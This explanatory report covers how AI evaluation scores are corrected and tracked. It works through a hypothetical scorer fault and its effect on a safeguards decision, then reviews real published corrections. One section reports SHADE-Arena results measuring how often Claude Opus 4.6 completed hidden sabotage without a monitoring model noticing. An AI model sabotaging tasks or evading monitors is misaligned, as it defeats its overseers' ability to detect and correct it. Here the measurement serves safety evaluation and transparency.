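3. She marks all 14 as disputed. The five claims take the same tag automatically, and the publishing software blocks any new document that contains them.
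4. The safety officer switches on the stronger safeguards that afternoon. This fault could only lower a score, and checkpoint 9 was five passes short of the threshold.
5. The engineer runs scorer 13 on the saved transcripts, starting with the most consequential claim. Two people read every run whose verdict changes.

| Order | Claim | Old score | Corrected score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Checkpoint 9 is below the 40% threshold | 37.5% | 41% | Withdrawn; the safeguards stay on |
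| 2 | System card: the model passed 37.5% of runs | 37.5% | 41% | Corrected publicly |
| 3 | Product page: the model solves over 60% of a set of chemistry problems | 61% | 64% | Still true, with a link to the new score |
| 4 | New training data improved troubleshooting by six points | 52%, then 58% | 57%, then 58% | Withdrawn |
| 5 | The next model's baseline is 37.5% | 37.5% | 41% | Replaced |

The fourth claim fails even though the team used the same scorer for both checkpoints. The older checkpoint wrote units more often, so the scorer's fault lowered its score by five points and didn't change the newer one's. A shared error cancels out in a comparison only if it affects both sides equally.

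Rescoring was enough here because the model never received the scorer's verdicts. If the harness had sent the model "wrong, try again" after a correct answer, the rest of the run would have gone differently, and the team would have had to repeat the runs.

A new score doesn't undo the period when people relied on the old one. Checkpoint 9 ran without the stronger safeguards for 41 days, so the developer also searches the usage logs from those days for requests that the safeguards would have blocked. Then it tells the owner of each claim, the outside evaluator and any regulator who received the old score. It also puts a notice on the first page of the system card:

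> On 18 June, we corrected the pass rate in section 3 from 37.5% to 41% because our scorer had wrongly rejected seven of 200 runs. The model meets our threshold for stronger safeguards, but it ran without them from 6 May to 16 June. The previous version of this card is still available.

### If nobody had recorded the links

Suppose the developer had kept the transcripts and scores but no record of which scorer produced each score. At forty results a week, it has produced about 380 in the 67 days since scorer 12 came into use on 10 April, and the engineer couldn't tell which 14 of them are affected. Under Srivastava's rules, evidence with no declared dependencies needs a retest after any change larger than a patch, so all 380 would need one.

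Rescoring 380 results may still be feasible, but finding the claims is harder. A search for "37.5%" finds the system card but not the sentence "the model is below our threshold". If staff had an 80% chance of finding each of the five claims by searching and asking around, they would have a 33% chance of finding all five, and a claim they missed might be the one behind decision 23.

If teams mark every dependency as critical to be safe, each update invalidates most of the evidence, and people will soon start overriding the register.

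### Published corrections

In May 2025, Anthropic published wrong results for the Claude Code Impossible Tasks evaluation in the Claude 4 system card. It published the correct results on 5 August, in an addendum about Claude Opus 4.1, but didn't correct the original card until 2 September. For four weeks, two official documents gave different results for the same test, and someone who read only the original card had no warning. The changelog gives both dates but refers readers to a footnote for the details instead of listing the old and new values.

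Later changelogs are often more specific. In February 2026, Anthropic lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, from 53.1% to 53.0%. It explained that a better detection method had found three more cases of cheating. The changelog in an earlier copy of the card ends a week before this correction, so a reader with both copies can check what changed.

The BrowseComp correction of 6 March shows that a corrected score depends on the correction method. Anthropic reran the 11 affected multi-agent problems, as described earlier, but for Opus 4.6's single-agent score it marked three answers as wrong without rerunning them, which lowered the score from 83.97% to 83.73%. Marking nine of Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers as wrong lowered that model's score from 74.72% to 74.01%. If Anthropic had rerun the single-agent problems and Opus 4.6 had also solved about 70%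 of them, its score would have dropped by less than 0.1 points. Anthropic also rechecked only the best single-agent configuration, so a chart of scores at different budgets now combines one corrected point with several unchecked ones. These differences are tiny, but they could matter near a threshold.

Some corrections concern provenance. The day after publishing the Claude Mythos Preview card, Anthropic removed a quotation that had come from a different model, Claude Opus 4.6. It also updated the findings of an outside group, Eleos AI Research, to match the latest version of that group's report. In June, it replaced "Mythos" with "Fable" on several charts in another card and corrected the effort setting at which one model had done best. The same changelog mentions "a minor error" in describing a result but doesn't say what it was, so readers can't judge whether it was minor.

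A correction can also change many results at once. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, gave Claude Opus 4.5 a 50% time horizon of 320 minutes. In March, METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* reported a fix that cut the values for recent models by up to 20%. If the full cut applied to Opus 4.5, its time horizon would fall to 256 minutes, moving it from above to below a five-hour policy threshold. The trend would hardly change, because a 20% cut is only about a third of a doubling. METR had calculated a doubling time of 89 days, and spreading the cut over two years would lengthen that to roughly 93 days.

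Sometimes the benchmark itself is flawed. In February 2026, OpenAI audited SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems. It examined the 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had tests that rejected correct solutions. It also found that leading models had been trained on some of the problems. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* and The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* cover the findings.

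OpenAI chose the problems where such faults were most likely, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. It amounts to about 82 problems, or at least 16.4% of the 500, which is still enough to make differences between top models hard to interpret. A model that solved everything else perfectly could score as low as 83.6%, while one that had memorised the expected solutions could score higher.

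In *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (June 2026), Epoch AI addressed errors in 42% of the problems in its entire mathematics benchmark. The corrected top tier has 43 problems, down from 50 at its launch in 2025. Anyone comparing a new score with an old one therefore needs to know which version each came from, or has to retest the older model.

### A flaw disclosed in private

SHADE-Arena, one of Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.6, measures whether a model can sabotage a task without being noticed. The model has to complete a long, ordinary job and a harmful side task while a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 4, monitors it for suspicious behaviour. According to the system card, Opus 4.6 succeeded 18% of the time when the monitor could read its reasoning, significantly more often than earlier models. Anthropic interpreted this as a real improvement in stealth. With reasoning switched off, Opus 4.6 succeeded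 16% of the time, compared with 26% for Opus 4.5. With a hidden scratchpad for planning, Opus 4.6 succeeded 46% of the time.

While METR was reviewing the Sabotage Risk Report, Anthropic told it privately that the SHADE-Arena experiments had methodological issues and that the model probably performed worse than reported. METR became slightly less worried about the ability those experiments measured, but slightly more inclined to expect undetected problems in the report's other experiments. Both reactions make sense, because overstating danger is the safer kind of error, but a process that misses such an error could also miss one that understates danger.

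The revised report that Anthropic gave METR on 3 March apparently didn't disclose the problem, since METR's review of that version repeats the point and still attributes it to private correspondence. METR (2026) promised a new review if the updated public report contained further changes that affected its opinions. It is unclear whether Anthropic ever corrected the SHADE-Arena results in the public report. The system card still gave the original SHADE-Arena figures after Anthropic corrected BrowseComp on 6 March, and its changelog didn't mention them.

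This doesn't look like an attempt to hide bad news, since a lower score would have made the model look safer. METR also considered the issue minor. But readers of the system card had no way of knowing that Anthropic doubted its figures. Anthropic could have added a sentence saying that the published figures were probably too high, even before it had better ones. A similar notice would have helped readers of the Claude 4 card in August 2025.

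### Keeping the old number

A correction should leave the original result visible, as a survey of 16 Anthropic employees shows. Reportedly, none of them thought that Opus 4.6 could soon replace an entry-level researcher. METR points out that, according to the system card, three had first called this likely and two had thought it was already possible. All five changed their answers after Anthropic followed up with them. They may have misunderstood the question, in which case zero is the better figure. But METR worried that the follow-up had pressured them, and a reader who sees only the zero can't consider that possibility.

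In PROV notation, the correction for checkpoint 9 looks like this:

```
entity(score-9b, [passes=82, scored=200])
activity(rescoring)
used(rescoring, transcripts-9, -)
used(rescoring, scorer-v13, -)
wasGeneratedBy(score-9b, rescoring, -)
wasDerivedFrom(score-9b, score-9a, [prov:type='prov:Revision'])
wasInvalidatedBy(score-9a, rescoring, -)
```

The last line marks the old score as no longer usable but doesn't delete it, so anyone who later asks why the developer cleared checkpoint 9 in May can see the 75 passes that the safety officer saw. Decision 23 also keeps its original text, with a dated note about what people learned afterwards.

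### When a new number reopens a decision

Most corrections shouldn't reopen anything. If every change of 0.1 points led to a new meeting, people would become reluctant to report small errors. The invented developer reopens a decision in four cases:

- The original rule gives a different answer with the corrected number.
- The answer is the same, but the reasoning in the decision record no longer supports it.
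- Several small corrections have together used up half the original margin.
- The fault suggests that other evidence behind the decision is wrong too.

The first case is easy to automate if the approver records how large a correction would change the decision when making it. For decision 23, that was five more passes. A script can then alert the safety officer when a correction reaches that figure. The second and fourth cases need a person who understands the argument.

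A reopened decision still has to go through the usual gate. If scorer 13 had lowered another model's score from 41% to 39%, that model's safeguards would have stayed on until the full review was complete.
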